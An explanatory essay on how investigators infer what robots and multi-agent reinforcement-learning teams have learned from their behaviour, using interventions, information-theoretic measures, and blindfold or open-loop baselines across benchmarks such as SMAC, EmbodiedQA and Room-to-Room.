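# Inferring what embodied and multi-agent systems have learned from their behaviour

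## Agents, observations and what an outsider can record

Behavioural inference means using an artificial agent's actions to work out what it has learned, without relying on its internal workings. People who train robots, game-playing programs and teams of software agents need it because training rewards results, and an agent can often get those results without learning the skill its designers intended.

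Two robots cross the same bridge. One turns its camera, finds the bridge on the left and goes left. The other turns left at this point on every run, whatever its camera shows. As long as the bridge stays where it is, both robots follow the same path and succeed. They would act differently if the bridge were somewhere else, but neither recording includes that case.

Real systems behave like the robot that always turns left. Vision-language-action models are neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a benchmark that alters familiar simulated scenes, describes a model that had learned to pick up salad dressing and put it in a basket. When the salad dressing was removed, the arm still went to the usual spot and closed its gripper on nothing. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the positions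 of the requested object and another one, then recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of their six models almost always closed it where the requested object had stood during training. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts. Nobody could have noticed this in an unaltered scene, because a model that finds the object and a model that returns to a familiar spot close the gripper in the same place.

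### One agent, then several

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward. At each time step, the world is in some state, the agent receives an observation and acts, and the action helps determine the next state. Partial observability means that the observation is not enough to identify the state, for example because a wall hides a bridge or the camera points the other way. The agent's history is everything it has observed and done so far. Its policy is the rule that maps this history to an action, or to a probability for each action. A policy can be written by a programmer or produced by training.

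An agent rarely stores the whole list. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind report on studying agents from outside, gives the agent a memory state instead: the new memory depends on the old memory and the new observation, and the action depends on the memory. Some agents keep no memory. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes policies that use only a single observation, usually called reactive policies. They can do arbitrarily worse than policies that use history, but they do well when the current observation contains the information the agent needs. The robot that always turns left has an even simpler policy, called open-loop, which follows a fixed schedule and ignores observations.

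According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), most such models are in effect reactive. They take in the current camera images, the instruction and often the position of the robot's body, but no earlier observations. If a robot saw a signpost three seconds ago and the signpost has since left the frame, what it saw can affect its next move only through something still visible or through the robot's current position. Déletang and colleagues point out that an agent may store information in its own position, and that an observer can't distinguish this from internal memory without intervening.

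With several agents, each has its own observations, its own history and its own local policy, and the local policies together make up the joint policy. The standard model is the Dec-POMDP (decentralised partially observable Markov decision process). In it the agents act at the same moment, each on what it alone has observed, and the team receives one shared reward. Amato writes the joint policy as a product:

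π(a | h) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ)

Here hᵢ is agent i's history and aᵢ its action. The product form means that, given all the histories, the agents' actions at that step are independent. Any statistical link between two agents' actions must therefore come from their histories. One may have seen the other move, or both may have seen the same thing. Much of the difficulty in judging teams comes from telling these two cases apart.

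### What counts as looking, and what counts as coordinating

*Revisiting Active Perception* (2016) defines an active perceiver as an agent that "knows why it wishes to sense", then chooses what to perceive and determines how, when and where. An outsider can't observe whether an agent knows why from a recording, so a behavioural test needs a definition based on how behaviour depends on observation. *Act, Sense, Act* (Li, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) comes close to one. It describes active perception as a loop of information-seeking action and "decision branching", in which later behaviour varies with what the agent has observed so far. In one of its tasks, a humanoid robot scans a table for a croissant that is out of view to the left or right, then picks it up.

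Active perception in this sense requires that a robot's observations depend on its earlier actions, and that its later actions depend on those observations. A robot that swivels its head at every junction and then turns left regardless fails the second condition, because it doesn't use what it sees. A robot that steers towards the bridge because its camera happens to face it fails the first, because it did nothing to obtain the information. That is ordinary passive perception. The survey *Active Visual Perception* (2025) adds that the process begins when the current observation cannot support the next decision. On that reading, looking should also depend on the robot's history, and the robot should look more when it lacks the answer. An agent may make very little use of what it finds. In *APPLE* (Schneider, de Farias and colleagues, 2025), agents move a touch sensor over an object and only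 have to report the result, for instance by naming the digit under the sensor.

Definitions of coordination vary more. The survey *Multi-Agent Coordination across Diverse Applications* (2025) repeats an older definition, "managing dependencies between activities", which covers almost anything a team does. For judging behaviour, a narrower definition works better, in which one agent's actions depend on another's in a way that serves their task. If two robots jam a doorway because each keeps following the other, their actions depend on each other but don't serve the task. The weak form of coordination is a convention, an arbitrary joint habit of agents that trained together, such as always keeping right in a corridor. A convention may fail with a partner trained elsewhere. In the stronger form, one robot steps aside because it saw the other step forward.

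Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, applied a stricter test of coordination to simulated predators. A pair had to capture more prey together than each member's results with a random partner would predict. The two also had to close in on the same prey, or flank it, more often than randomly moving predators do. They needed the stricter test because one predator could capture prey alone, so a high capture rate did not require teamwork.

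### Three levels of access

How much of this an investigator can establish depends on what she can do to the agent.

An outsider who has only recordings can count how often left turns coincide with a bridge on the left, and this count is informative if the logs include bridges on both sides. She cannot produce a case that the logs lack. This limit is mathematical as well as practical. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all causal models, observational data do not determine what an intervention would do.

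An outsider who can rerun the agent in situations of her choosing can move the bridge to the right and watch what happens. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of AI auditing, values this ability because it lets an auditor inspect a system prospectively, by giving it new inputs, without seeing inside. But if a robot misses the moved bridge in a rerun from the start, the outsider still can't tell whether it never looked or looked but didn't use what it saw.

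An investigator who can alter a run midway can separate these. She can let the robot look and then blank the camera, move the bridge while the camera points elsewhere, or replace the partner with a stranger for the rest of the run. Déletang and colleagues used a simulator that could rewind a run to any step, change the state there and continue from that point as a new branch. With the random seed held constant, any later difference between the two branches comes from the change.

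None of these levels requires access to the agent's internals, so they differ from the usual levels in AI auditing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) classifies access mainly by how much of a system's internals an auditor can examine. Black-box users design inputs and study outputs, grey-box users get limited access to the inner workings, and white-box users get full access, including to the network's weights and its activations (the numbers it computes as it runs). "Outside-the-box" access adds material such as documents and training data. Someone who has only recordings has less than black-box access, because they cannot choose the inputs.

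Investigators often cannot examine a system's internals. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) observes that a firm deploying another company's model typically has the logs and prompts but not the weights, while a regulator may have only inputs and outputs. Activations disappear almost at once, and operators rarely save them. A provider may also update a model without notice, so that an investigator reruns a different system from the one that acted.

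Even complete access to a network's internals can mislead an observer about its behaviour. Zhang and colleagues measured attention inside π0.5, or how strongly the words naming the object drew on each patch of the camera image. When the object moved, the attention moved with it, reaching 6.4 times the image average, but the arm mostly did not follow. To find out why, the researchers intervened inside the network. Blocking the route by which the instruction acts through the image cut reaches to the moved object from 29 in 200 to none (a stricter count than the earlier 42). Blocking the route by which the instruction acts directly on movement raised them to 64, and the network still reached the object in 199 of 200 runs in the original scenes. The attention measurement was accurate, but the researchers needed the interventions to learn how the attention affected the arm.

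### Mutual information and the shared light

Recordings of two agents often show their moves going together. Mutual information measures how strongly:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ ( p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) )

The sum runs over all pairs of values, and p(x, y) is the probability of a pair. The result, in bits, is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y for someone who learns X. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. Conditional mutual information makes the same comparison within each value of a third variable Z:

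I(X; Y | Z) = Σ p(x, y, z) log₂ ( p(x, y | z) / (p(x | z) p(y | z)) )

This is what X adds to a prediction of Y for someone who already knows Z. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) use these quantities to build diagnostics for teams in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, and warn that they measure statistical dependence, not cause.

Suppose agents A and B each choose left or right. Over many runs both go left 40% of the time, both go right 40%, and each of the two mixed outcomes takes 10%. Each agent alone goes left half the time, so independent agents would produce every outcome 25% of the time. The mutual information is

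2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4 / 0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.25) ≈ 0.542 − 0.264 ≈ 0.28 bits.

An even choice between left and right has one bit of uncertainty, so knowing A's move removes a little over a quarter of the uncertainty about B's move.

Now suppose that a light at the junction shows left or right at random, and that each agent follows it with probability q and ignores the other agent. They agree when both follow the light or both go against it, so q² + (1 − q)² = 0.8, and q ≈ 0.887. The table of outcomes is the same as before, so the mutual information is still 0.28 bits. In the runs where the light shows left, the four outcomes have probabilities 0.787, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.013, and each is the product of the agents' separate probabilities, 0.887 or 0.113. Every logarithm in the sum is therefore log₂ 1 = 0. The same holds when the light shows right, so I(A; B | light) = 0. The light is a confounder,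 a common cause that makes two things vary together although neither affects the other.

Planners sometimes provide a shared signal like this light on purpose. *Optimizing Memory-Bounded Controllers for Decentralized POMDPs* (2012) uses the example of a coin toss that both agents see before each move. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) notes that such a signal can improve a team with limited memory, even though it gives no agent any information about what the others have observed. The table is the same whether the agents learned together to use the light, and so have a convention, or each follow it for their own reasons and have learned nothing jointly.

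Atif and colleagues ran into the problem when they tried to use the mutual information between two predators' moves to distinguish coordination through moves from coordination through the environment. The mutual information rose whenever both predators reacted to the same situation, even when neither responded to the other, so they reported it without interpreting it that way.

The choice of Z also needs care. If B watches A and copies it, and Z is B's view of A, then I(A; B | Z) is zero even though B is responding to A. Two robots that follow a convention of always keeping right also have zero mutual information, because their behaviour doesn't vary.

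### Observing a move and forcing it

Somebody who takes over A's controls can distinguish the effect of the light from a genuine response. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(A = left) is an intervention that makes A go left regardless of its policy. *Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus* (Raginsky, 2011) describes such an intervention as "surgery" on the system, which deletes the equation that normally determines the variable, inserts the chosen value and leaves the other equations alone.

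Observing A = left is different, because it is evidence about the light. Among runs in which A happened to go left, the light showed left with probability 0.887, so

P(B = left | A = left) = 0.887 × 0.887 + 0.113 × 0.113 ≈ 0.8.

Forcing A leaves the light at even odds:

P(B = left | do(A = left)) = 0.5 × 0.887 + 0.5 × 0.113 = 0.5.

If instead A chooses at random and B copies it 80% of the time, the table of outcomes is again the same, but forcing A to go left now makes B go left with probability 0.8. The table would also be the same if A copied B. Mutual information is symmetric, so it cannot distinguish these two cases, but forcing each agent in turn can.

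| What produces the table | P(B = left given A = left) | P(B = left given do(A = left)) | P(A = left given do(B = left)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow a light | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B copies A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| A copies B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The same notation applies to the robots at the bridge. Under do(bridge = right), the robot that looks goes right and the other still goes left.

An investigator with only recordings could have calculated the 0.5 for the light, provided that the log included the light and that A and B had no other common cause. *Directed Information* (2026), a monograph on measures of directed dependence, stresses that such assumptions decide whether anyone can recover a causal effect from observational data at all. An investigator cannot tell from the log alone whether it omits a common cause. An investigator who sets A's move at random does not need to know,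 because nothing that influences B affects which move is chosen.

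## Stating the claim and ruling out simpler ways to succeed

An investigator who can force an agent's move still has to decide which move to force and what result to expect. She can't decide either from just the impression that two agents "work together". Suppose two delivery robots share a doorway, and robot B usually stops just before robot A comes through. An observer might say that B gives way to A, but she can't test that until she says what B would do if it weren't giving way.

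A testable version of her claim is that B stops because its camera shows A approaching. If so, B should drive straight through when A stays in another room, and stop later when A arrives later. This claim names a piece of information (the sight of A), an action (stopping) and a comparison (runs with and without A). If B stops just as often when A is away, the claim is wrong. She should write it down before watching any new runs, because afterwards she could make almost any result fit "they work together". B could be giving way if it stops, or clearing the path if it doesn't.

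### Four strengths of claim

The weakest claim worth testing is that the action depends on the information. Suppose the investigator decides at random whether to send A. If B stops in 90% of the runs with A and 20% of the runs without it, then B's stopping depends on A, though it may still serve no purpose.

A stronger claim is that the dependence improves results, meaning that the robots collide more or take longer when B can't see A. Dependence often brings no such benefit. In an audit of 37 cooperative scenarios, Tessera and colleagues found that all the learned policies depended on history, although only 43% needed memory to score well.

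The dependence may also disappear outside the training conditions. To claim that it persists, the investigator has to test B with a wider doorway, a slower A, or an A of another colour. The wording of the claim determines which changes are fair. For example, if the claim is that B gives way to robots, B should also give way to a green robot, but it need not give way to a cat.

The claim that B has the skill of giving way is stronger still. If A breaks down in the doorway, a robot that stops whenever it sees A will keep waiting. A robot with the skill would go around A, and if A were waiting for it, it would go first. Similarly, a robot that has learned to gather information should look elsewhere when its first look fails, and stop once it has the answer. No set number of variations in the situation separates a skill from a reliable response, so the investigator has to choose in advance which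 ones she would accept as sufficient, and others may reasonably want more.

### Rival explanations and what each predicts

B might stop at the door for reasons unrelated to giving way. For example, it may pause for two seconds at every doorway, and A may happen to arrive at the same moment. If so, B will also pause when the corridor is empty, and if A is delayed by ten seconds, B will still pause at its usual time, before A arrives.

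Both robots may instead be responding to a common cause, such as a chime that sounds when the door opens. If the chime is the cause, B will stop when it sounds without A, and keep moving when A comes through without the chime.

The environment may also serve as the agent's memory. For example, a robot might turn left when it passes a sign and later only follow its own heading. If the investigator turns the robot to face forwards again, a robot that relied on its heading will have lost its record of the sign, but one with an internal memory can still go left.

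The same thing can happen in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own, and have to work out their own from clues. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, found that policies without memory scored almost as well at two-player Hanabi as policies with it. Their agents could see the whole discard pile, which left them less to remember because it records past play. The researchers add that showing agents less information might make memory necessary.

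Training can also make one robot respond to another in a way that doesn't improve their performance. Suppose that during training A usually appeared near sharp bends, where slowing down helped, and that B now slows whenever it sees A's yellow casing. B responds to A only because of where A used to appear. Hiding A will change how B moves but not how well the two robots perform. An investigator who tests only whether B's behaviour depends on A will miss this alternative explanation.

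Finally, the pattern may come from the observer. Counting B's stops will show whether B stops more often near A than elsewhere. If observers are projecting purposes onto machines, they would probably also describe a scripted robot in the same terms as one that has learned.

### What observers bring to the recording

In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied what people infer from watching an agent learn. Nine people, five of whom knew something about reinforcement learning, watched recordings of a simple agent learning to cross a frozen lake without falling through the holes. The lake was a small grid of tiles, and the agent kept a table with a value for each move from each tile. The participants thought aloud while imagining themselves as the agent's teacher, though they couldn't intervene. The interviewers also asked them what was going on in the agent's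 "brain" and why it was acting as it did.

The interviews produced 264 statements, which the researchers grouped by meaning. They identified four themes: the agent's goals (23 statements), what it knew (36), how it made decisions (50) and how it learned (18). Participants said that the agent wanted to understand its environment, or that it was thinking about which row to try next. One inference was that it aimed to reach the exit as safely as possible, although nothing in the reward concerned safety.

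A second study asked 34 people written questions about a simulated cleaning robot and a robot arm pushing a box of medication. Their 816 responses contained 1,105 statements, and the same four themes appeared. This was to be expected, because each person had to answer a question on each theme after each of six clips (34 × 6 × 4 = 816). The interviews are better evidence that people come up with these ideas unprompted, but in them the agent appeared as a little elf and the question mentioned its brain. Hilpert and colleagues acknowledge that both may have encouraged people to describe it as a person.

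Neither study measured how often the observers were right. The researchers compared people's ratings of how much of the task a robot had learned with its actual progress, and the two rose together. They sorted the statements about goals and knowledge by theme but didn't check them against what the agent had learned. Some were fairly accurate. One participant said that the agent knew which tiles to avoid because it had memorised them, which is a reasonable description of a table of values. People readily explain a learning agent by its goals and knowledge, but the studies give no error rate for these explanations. Measuring one would require mixing in recordings of reference agents, including some that had learned nothing.

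Psychologists faced this problem with animals long before researchers trained robots. Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s, answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied who asked the questions and what the horse could see. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or was out of sight. He had been stopping when he saw the slight, involuntary movements people made as his taps reached the right number. Hans did use information to earn rewards, but people were wrong about which information he used.

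A few years earlier the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan had proposed a rule, known as Morgan's canon, that we should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. For artificial agents, this means not crediting a team with coordination if a routine would account for what it does. Critics usually object that the simplest explanation is not always the true one, which Morgan himself accepted. It also isn't obvious which explanation of a trained network is the simplest. Storing a separate reaction for every partner and doorway requires no general understanding of giving way, but it takes far more storage than one general rule. The canon is more useful for deciding what to test first. If a routine and a skill would both produce all the behaviour seen so far, the investigator needs a case where they would produce different behaviour.

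### Giving the task to an agent that lacks the skill

Before studying the agent in question, the investigator can build or train another agent that cannot have the skill, give it the same task, and see how well it does.

How strongly a pass suggests that an agent has a skill depends on how often agents without the skill also pass. Suppose 97% of agents with the skill pass the task. If 95% of agents without it also pass, a pass multiplies the odds that an agent has the skill by 97/95, or about 1.02, which barely changes them. If only 5% of agents without the skill pass, the factor is 97/5, or about 19.

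In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) ran this test on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), then a standard benchmark for cooperating agents. Each agent in SMAC controls one unit in a battle from the video game StarCraft II, against an army controlled by the game's own program. Successful teams concentrate their fire on one enemy at a time, or draw enemies into a chase while keeping their distance. Both tactics look like close coordination between agents that are watching the battle and one another.

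There was a theoretical reason to doubt that doing well in SMAC requires a team to use its observations. Each scenario starts with the same units in the same places. If the game also responds identically to identical moves, a given sequence of joint actions always produces the same sequence of states. A team can then choose the best moves from the timestep alone and do as well as it would using its observations.

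Ellis and colleagues therefore used two popular algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX, to train open-loop policies, which received the time step and the agent's identity number but no observations of allies or enemies. Overall, these policies did significantly worse than ordinary policies that could see the battle. But the open-loop MAPPO policy matched the ordinary one on four scenarios that Ellis and colleagues single out, and it still won often on others. At least one of the two algorithms found a good open-loop policy on 10 of SMAC's 14 scenarios. So on most of the benchmark, a respectable win rate was little evidence that agents were responding to the enemy, let alone to each other.

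These open-loop agents could still sometimes detect a nearby enemy. Each agent in SMAC also receives a list of the actions currently available, which includes an attack only when the target is within range, and Ellis and colleagues left this list in place. The results may therefore overstate what a pure schedule can achieve.

QMIX learns to estimate how much reward the team can still expect after a given joint action. In a second experiment, Ellis and colleagues trained new networks to reproduce these estimates with everything about the battle hidden. The typical error was 5 to 10% of the average value for most of a battle and peaked at about 15%. This is less direct evidence than the win rates, since the choice between two moves may decide a fight even if their values differ by less than 10%.

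They then built a new version, SMACv2, with randomly chosen units, random starting positions, and more realistic ranges for sight and attack. The open-loop policy failed on every map in this version. Its failure is informative mainly where the armies were equal, because sighted teams won roughly half of those battles but rarely won when the enemy had extra units.

Ruling out a fixed routine doesn't establish coordination. In SMACv2, each agent could still be reacting to the enemies it sees, so the enemies would be a common cause of all the agents' moves. Ellis and colleagues argue that hidden information makes a task truly decentralised only if one agent has it, another needs it, and the other can't infer it from its own observations. They created this situation in an additional challenge with six agents against five enemies. In its hardest setting, only the first agent to spot an enemy can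 see that enemy for the rest of the battle. MAPPO and QMIX came close to solving some maps when every agent could see the enemies in range, but they struggled to reach even modest win rates in the hardest setting, so these teams had not learned to pass on much of what one member knew.

### Blindfolds

The matching comparison for an agent that should be looking around is an agent that can't see. In embodied question answering, an agent starts somewhere in a simulated house and receives a question such as "What color is the car?" It has to find the car, look at it and answer. In *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA*, Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues (2018) trained a very simple model on the questions alone, without it ever entering the house. The model averaged numerical representations of the words and used the average to choose an answer.

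In *Revisiting EmbodiedQA*, Wu, Jiang and Yang (2019) report an accuracy of 50.34% for a model that could not see, and compare it with agents that could. The table shows accuracy for agents that started 10, 30 and 50 steps from the object.

| Method | 10 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the commonest answer | 17.15% | 17.15% | 17.15% |
| Give the usual answer to the most similar training question | 48.45% | 48.45% | 48.45% |
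| Question-only model | 50.34% | 50.34% | 50.34% |
| Best earlier agent with vision | 53.58% | 46.21% | 44.32% |

The agent with vision led only when it started about a metre from the object. With 933 test questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so even that lead was modest.

Anand and colleagues examined the questions to find out why. All but six of the 933 test questions also occurred in the training set, so a model could learn their usual answers. The dataset's designers had already removed the questions with the most predictable answers, but the remaining answers were still predictable enough for this to work. The question-only model got 53% of the colour questions right and 52% of those about which room an object was in. It got only 9% right on questions about what was on, above, below or next to something, which were rare in training and had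 more varied answers.

Comparing the sighted agents only with a baseline that always gives the most common answer would have hidden all this. An agent that scores 44% seems to have learned to find things when that baseline scores 17%. *EfficientEQA* (2024) presents a later system that explores a house to answer open-ended questions, and uses a more demanding baseline. It gives GPT-4o the questions alone, to test how well general knowledge of the world can answer them.

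Vision did affect where the sighted agents went, though. Wu and colleagues compared how much closer to the object each method brought the agent. From a starting distance of 11 metres, the best earlier agent ended 1.7 metres closer, while the blind baseline ended slightly farther away. But after that much progress the car was usually still out of sight, and the answers were no better. Claims that an agent moves towards the object and that it answers from what it saw therefore need separate tests.

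Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, applied blindfolds more widely. They replaced an input with zeros and retrained the same network, so that the blind and sighted versions had the same size and structure. A high score on IQUAD V1, a question-answering dataset whose designers had randomised the scenes, does require using the scene. In unseen rooms, a model given the question and a full view of the scene answered 88.3% correctly, while a model given only the question answered 41.7% correctly, no better than always giving the most common answer.

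Navigation gave the opposite result. In the Room-to-Room task, an agent follows a written route through photographs of real homes. In houses that weren't used in training, the full model reached the goal 19.6% of the time, and a version without vision reached it 22.1% of the time. The version without vision still received the instructions, its own previous action, and a signal when a wall blocked the way. It could also learn patterns in the training routes, such as not turning left immediately after turning right and going forward about the usual distance. Together, these inputs and patterns were enough to match the full model.

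### Agents that can see and don't need to

Teams can learn to do without observations even when their task is to predict one another's actions. Tessera and colleagues' 2025 study used a "Prediction Game" for four agents. At each step, an agent saw what its two neighbours had just done, chose its own action, and predicted the actions of all the other agents. The team received a shared reward for accurate predictions. Blind versions of the agents saw nothing, not even the time step or their own past actions.

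Sighted teams scored 9.97 with memory and 9.59 without it, while blind teams scored 8.94 with memory and 9.23 without it. A blind network without memory receives the same empty input at every step, so its action probabilities cannot change, yet its team did almost as well as the sighted teams. The agents had settled on particular actions as a convention, which made them easy to predict.

Tessera and colleagues then replaced two members of each team with agents that followed fixed cycles of actions. Scores fell to between 4.04 and 4.80, and the sighted agents did no better than the blind ones. Tessera and colleagues conclude that the sighted agents had learned to ignore their observations. That may be slightly too strong, since the sighted team with memory had scored a point more than its blind counterpart before the change. But if the agents did use their sight, it didn't help them with new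 partners.

### A task that doesn't need the skill proves nothing about the agent

These networks could learn to predict a partner, but the original game had not required it. When Tessera and colleagues trained them from scratch alongside the cycling agents, the networks with memory learned to infer where each partner was in its cycle. Networks without memory did worse, and blind ones failed.

An agent may also use a skill that its task doesn't require, so the success of a simpler method doesn't show that the agent isn't using the skill. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) made simulated robots walk with simple oscillators, which move the joints in a fixed rhythm and ignore the sensors. The oscillators performed respectably in five environments. When the researchers added noise to the sensors or made them fail, the learned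 controllers for the same robots lost more performance than the oscillators did, which shows that the learned controllers had been using their sensors.

A blind agent's success therefore makes the score weaker evidence, but it does not show what any other agent has learned. To find that out, the investigator has to change something and observe how that agent responds.

### A baseline may fail for want of training

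An agent without the skill may fail because the task requires that skill, or just because the agent trained badly. In a SMAC scenario that sets two units against 64, an open-loop policy did well when trained with QMIX but learned nothing when trained with MAPPO. The MAPPO result alone would have suggested that the agents need observations.

This matters for SMACv2 because Ellis and colleagues based the open-loop policy they tried there on MAPPO. They do have supporting evidence from repeating the experiment with the value estimates. Hiding the battle raised the error by at least 12% of the average value on every SMACv2 map they tested, but by at most 7% on the SMAC maps. The random starting positions are also a reason to expect any fixed schedule to fail.

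The Room-to-Room result shows how much the training method can change the comparison. Thomason and colleagues trained every version in two ways. In the first, the agent followed the correct route whatever it predicted. In the second, it followed its own predictions and learned from the resulting mistakes. The table gives success rates in unseen houses.

| What the agent receives | Trained on the correct route | Trained on its own route |
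|---|---|---|
| Vision, instructions, previous action | 19.6% | 21.8% |
| Instructions, previous action | 22.1% | 13.9% |
| Vision, previous action | 16.6% | 13.3% |
| Previous action only | 17.1% | 3.2% |

The fair comparison is between the best blind agent that anyone can train and the best sighted one. The blind agent from the first method, at 22.1%, matches the best sighted agent from either method, so on these figures vision adds nothing. Someone who had used only the second method would have reported that vision adds about eight points. The investigator should therefore try more than one training method and tune the blind agent as carefully as the sighted one. She should also remove only the ability that the claim is about. For a claim about choosing where to look, a robot with its camera fixed in place is a closer comparison than a blind robot.

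A researcher can sometimes calculate the best that an agent without the skill could do. In the Prediction Game, a cycling partner repeats each action for k steps and starts each episode with one of k equally likely offsets. If k is 3 and there are at least three actions, then three different actions are equally likely at any step for an agent that can't see the partner. That agent can predict the partner correctly at most a third of the time on average, however long it trains.

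## Measuring how far agents' actions depend on each other

An investigator with recordings of robots A and B at their doorway can calculate how much knowing something about A improves her predictions of B's moves. There are several measures of this improvement. They differ in which facts about A they use and which facts about B they take into account first.

### Moves made at the same moment

The simplest measure is the mutual information between two agents' simultaneous moves. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026), which has a language model design rewards for teams, calculates it for each pair of agents and scales it to lie between 0 and 1:

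NMI = I(A; B) / √(H(A) H(B))

H(A) is the entropy of A's moves, meaning the uncertainty about them in bits. The paper interprets a higher score as a sign that the agents' choices of action are more interdependent. But two agents that follow the same light and ignore each other, as in the earlier example, would score 0.28, the same as if one copied the other.

Tessera and colleagues, whose audit of cooperative benchmarks came up in the previous section, use a measure that takes account of what the agents can see. Their action coupling (AA) is

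AA = I(Aᵢ; Aⱼ | Oᵢ, Oⱼ)

where Aᵢ and Oᵢ are agent i's action and observation at one time step. It measures how far two agents' moves still go together among moments when A's observation was the same and B's was too. For the two light-followers, AA is zero if the recorded observations include the light and 0.28 bits if they omit it.

The two agents act at the same moment, so a positive AA can't mean that one responded to the other's move. Because each draws its action from its own policy, their moves can be related beyond what their current observations explain only if both remember something relevant, such as a light that has since gone out or who went first last time. Agents without memory therefore have an exact AA of zero. Like plain mutual information, AA is also zero for a pair that always keeps right.

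### What one agent's past adds

The audit's second measure, private information flow (PIF), is meant to show whether one agent holds information that matters for another's action. With h for an agent's full history, including its current observation, the formula is

PIF(i → j) = I(hᵢ; Aⱼ | hⱼ)

This measures how much A's history improves a prediction of B's action for someone who already knows everything B has seen and done. But B can act only on its own history. If A discovers that a corridor is blocked and B changes course as a result, the information must have reached B, so it is already in B's history and A's history adds nothing. The exact value is therefore zero for any team whose members act separately, as in a Dec-POMDP.

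Estimates come out positive because they are calculated from less than the full history. Tessera and colleagues work from limited data and replace the full history with a window of the last few steps or, for networks with memory, the network's internal state. (An outsider without access to the network would have to use the window.) A's record may then include something that B saw but the investigator's summary of B's history left out. A positive estimate therefore suggests that the two histories overlap in a way that matters for B's action, but not that A had information B lacked.

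Directed action information (DAI) looks only at what happened before the current step:

DAI(i → j) = (1/T) Σₜ I(hᵢ(t−1); Aⱼ(t) | hⱼ(t−1))

The sum runs over the T steps of an episode, and h(t−1) is the history up to the previous step. Because the formula leaves out B's current observation, it can detect something A did that B is only now seeing. It also covers the whole past, so the investigator needn't guess how long B takes to react. In one of the audit's scenarios, a speaker that cannot move sees which landmark is the goal, and a listener that can move receives only a message of three numbers. In that scenario, DAI exceeded 15% of the uncertainty that remained about the listener's next action once its own past was known. DAI stayed low in a scenario where each agent had the relevant goal information at every step.

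A shared cause can still produce a high value. Suppose the light changes at random at every step, and A sees each change one step before B. If a robot follows the light 88.7% of the time, knowing the light leaves 0.51 bits of uncertainty about each move, so A's record provides the other 0.49 bits about B's next move, while B's record provides no information about A's. An investigator would conclude that A leads and B follows, although neither robot sees the other.

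### Transfer entropy and a published critique

Researchers in fields from cell biology to the study of consciousness use a close relative of DAI called transfer entropy:

T(X → Y) = I(Yₜ; past of X | past of Y)

Transfer entropy measures how much the past of one series improves a prediction of another when the second series' own past is already known. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (*Information Flows?*, 2015) accept it as a measure of prediction but object to calling it a flow of information. They give two small examples, which are easy to restate for robots.

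In the first example, A goes left or right at random. B repeats its last move if A just went left, and switches if A went right. The transfer entropy from A to B is one bit, which is all the uncertainty about B's next move. Yet B's next move can't be predicted at all from A's last move alone or from B's last move alone, only from both together. An observer who considered A's past first could equally well attribute the whole bit to B's past.

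In the second, a third robot, C, goes left if A and B have just made the same move and right if they haven't. The transfer entropy from A to C and from B to C is zero, although A and B together determine what C does. Causation entropy, a variant that also conditions on the other robot's past, recovers the missing bit of information.

Both results arise because conditioning on a variable can add information as well as remove it. Partial information decomposition splits the information that two inputs carry about an output into a redundant part, which either input supplies alone, a unique part for each input, and a synergistic part, which only the two together supply. The mutual information between one input and the output is that input's unique part plus the redundant part. Conditioning on the other input removes the redundant part but adds the synergistic one. Directed information is essentially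 a sum of transfer entropies, so James and colleagues conclude that it has the same flaws.

The first example does little to weaken a claim that B responds to A, because A does affect B, and forcing A to go right would make B switch. But it would be a mistake to treat the bit as a message that A sent. The second example is more worrying because an investigator who checks a large team pair by pair can miss a robot that responds to two others jointly. The audit's measures are all pairwise, and one of its battles has 20 units on each side.

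*Inter-Scale Information Flow as a Surrogate for Downward Causation* (2017), a study of spiral waves, offers a partial check by comparing transfer entropy with a version that excludes synergy. If the two are equal, synergy did not inflate the transfer entropy. The comparison does not help with C, because its pairwise transfer entropies are already zero.

### An audit of 37 scenarios

Tessera and colleagues trained teams on 37 scenarios from five families of benchmark: MPE, SMAX, MaBrax, Overcooked and Hanabi. In MPE, agents move on a plane. SMAX is a remake of the StarCraft battles, with the original maps and redesigned ones in the style of SMACv2. In MaBrax, agents control different joints of a simulated robot, and in Overcooked, they are cooks in a shared kitchen.

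They used ten training seeds and two algorithms. In IPPO, each agent learns its own estimate of future reward, while in MAPPO the estimate uses information from the whole team during training. With each algorithm, they trained recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next, and memoryless ones. In the original Overcooked, agents can observe the whole state of the game, so they used only IPPO.

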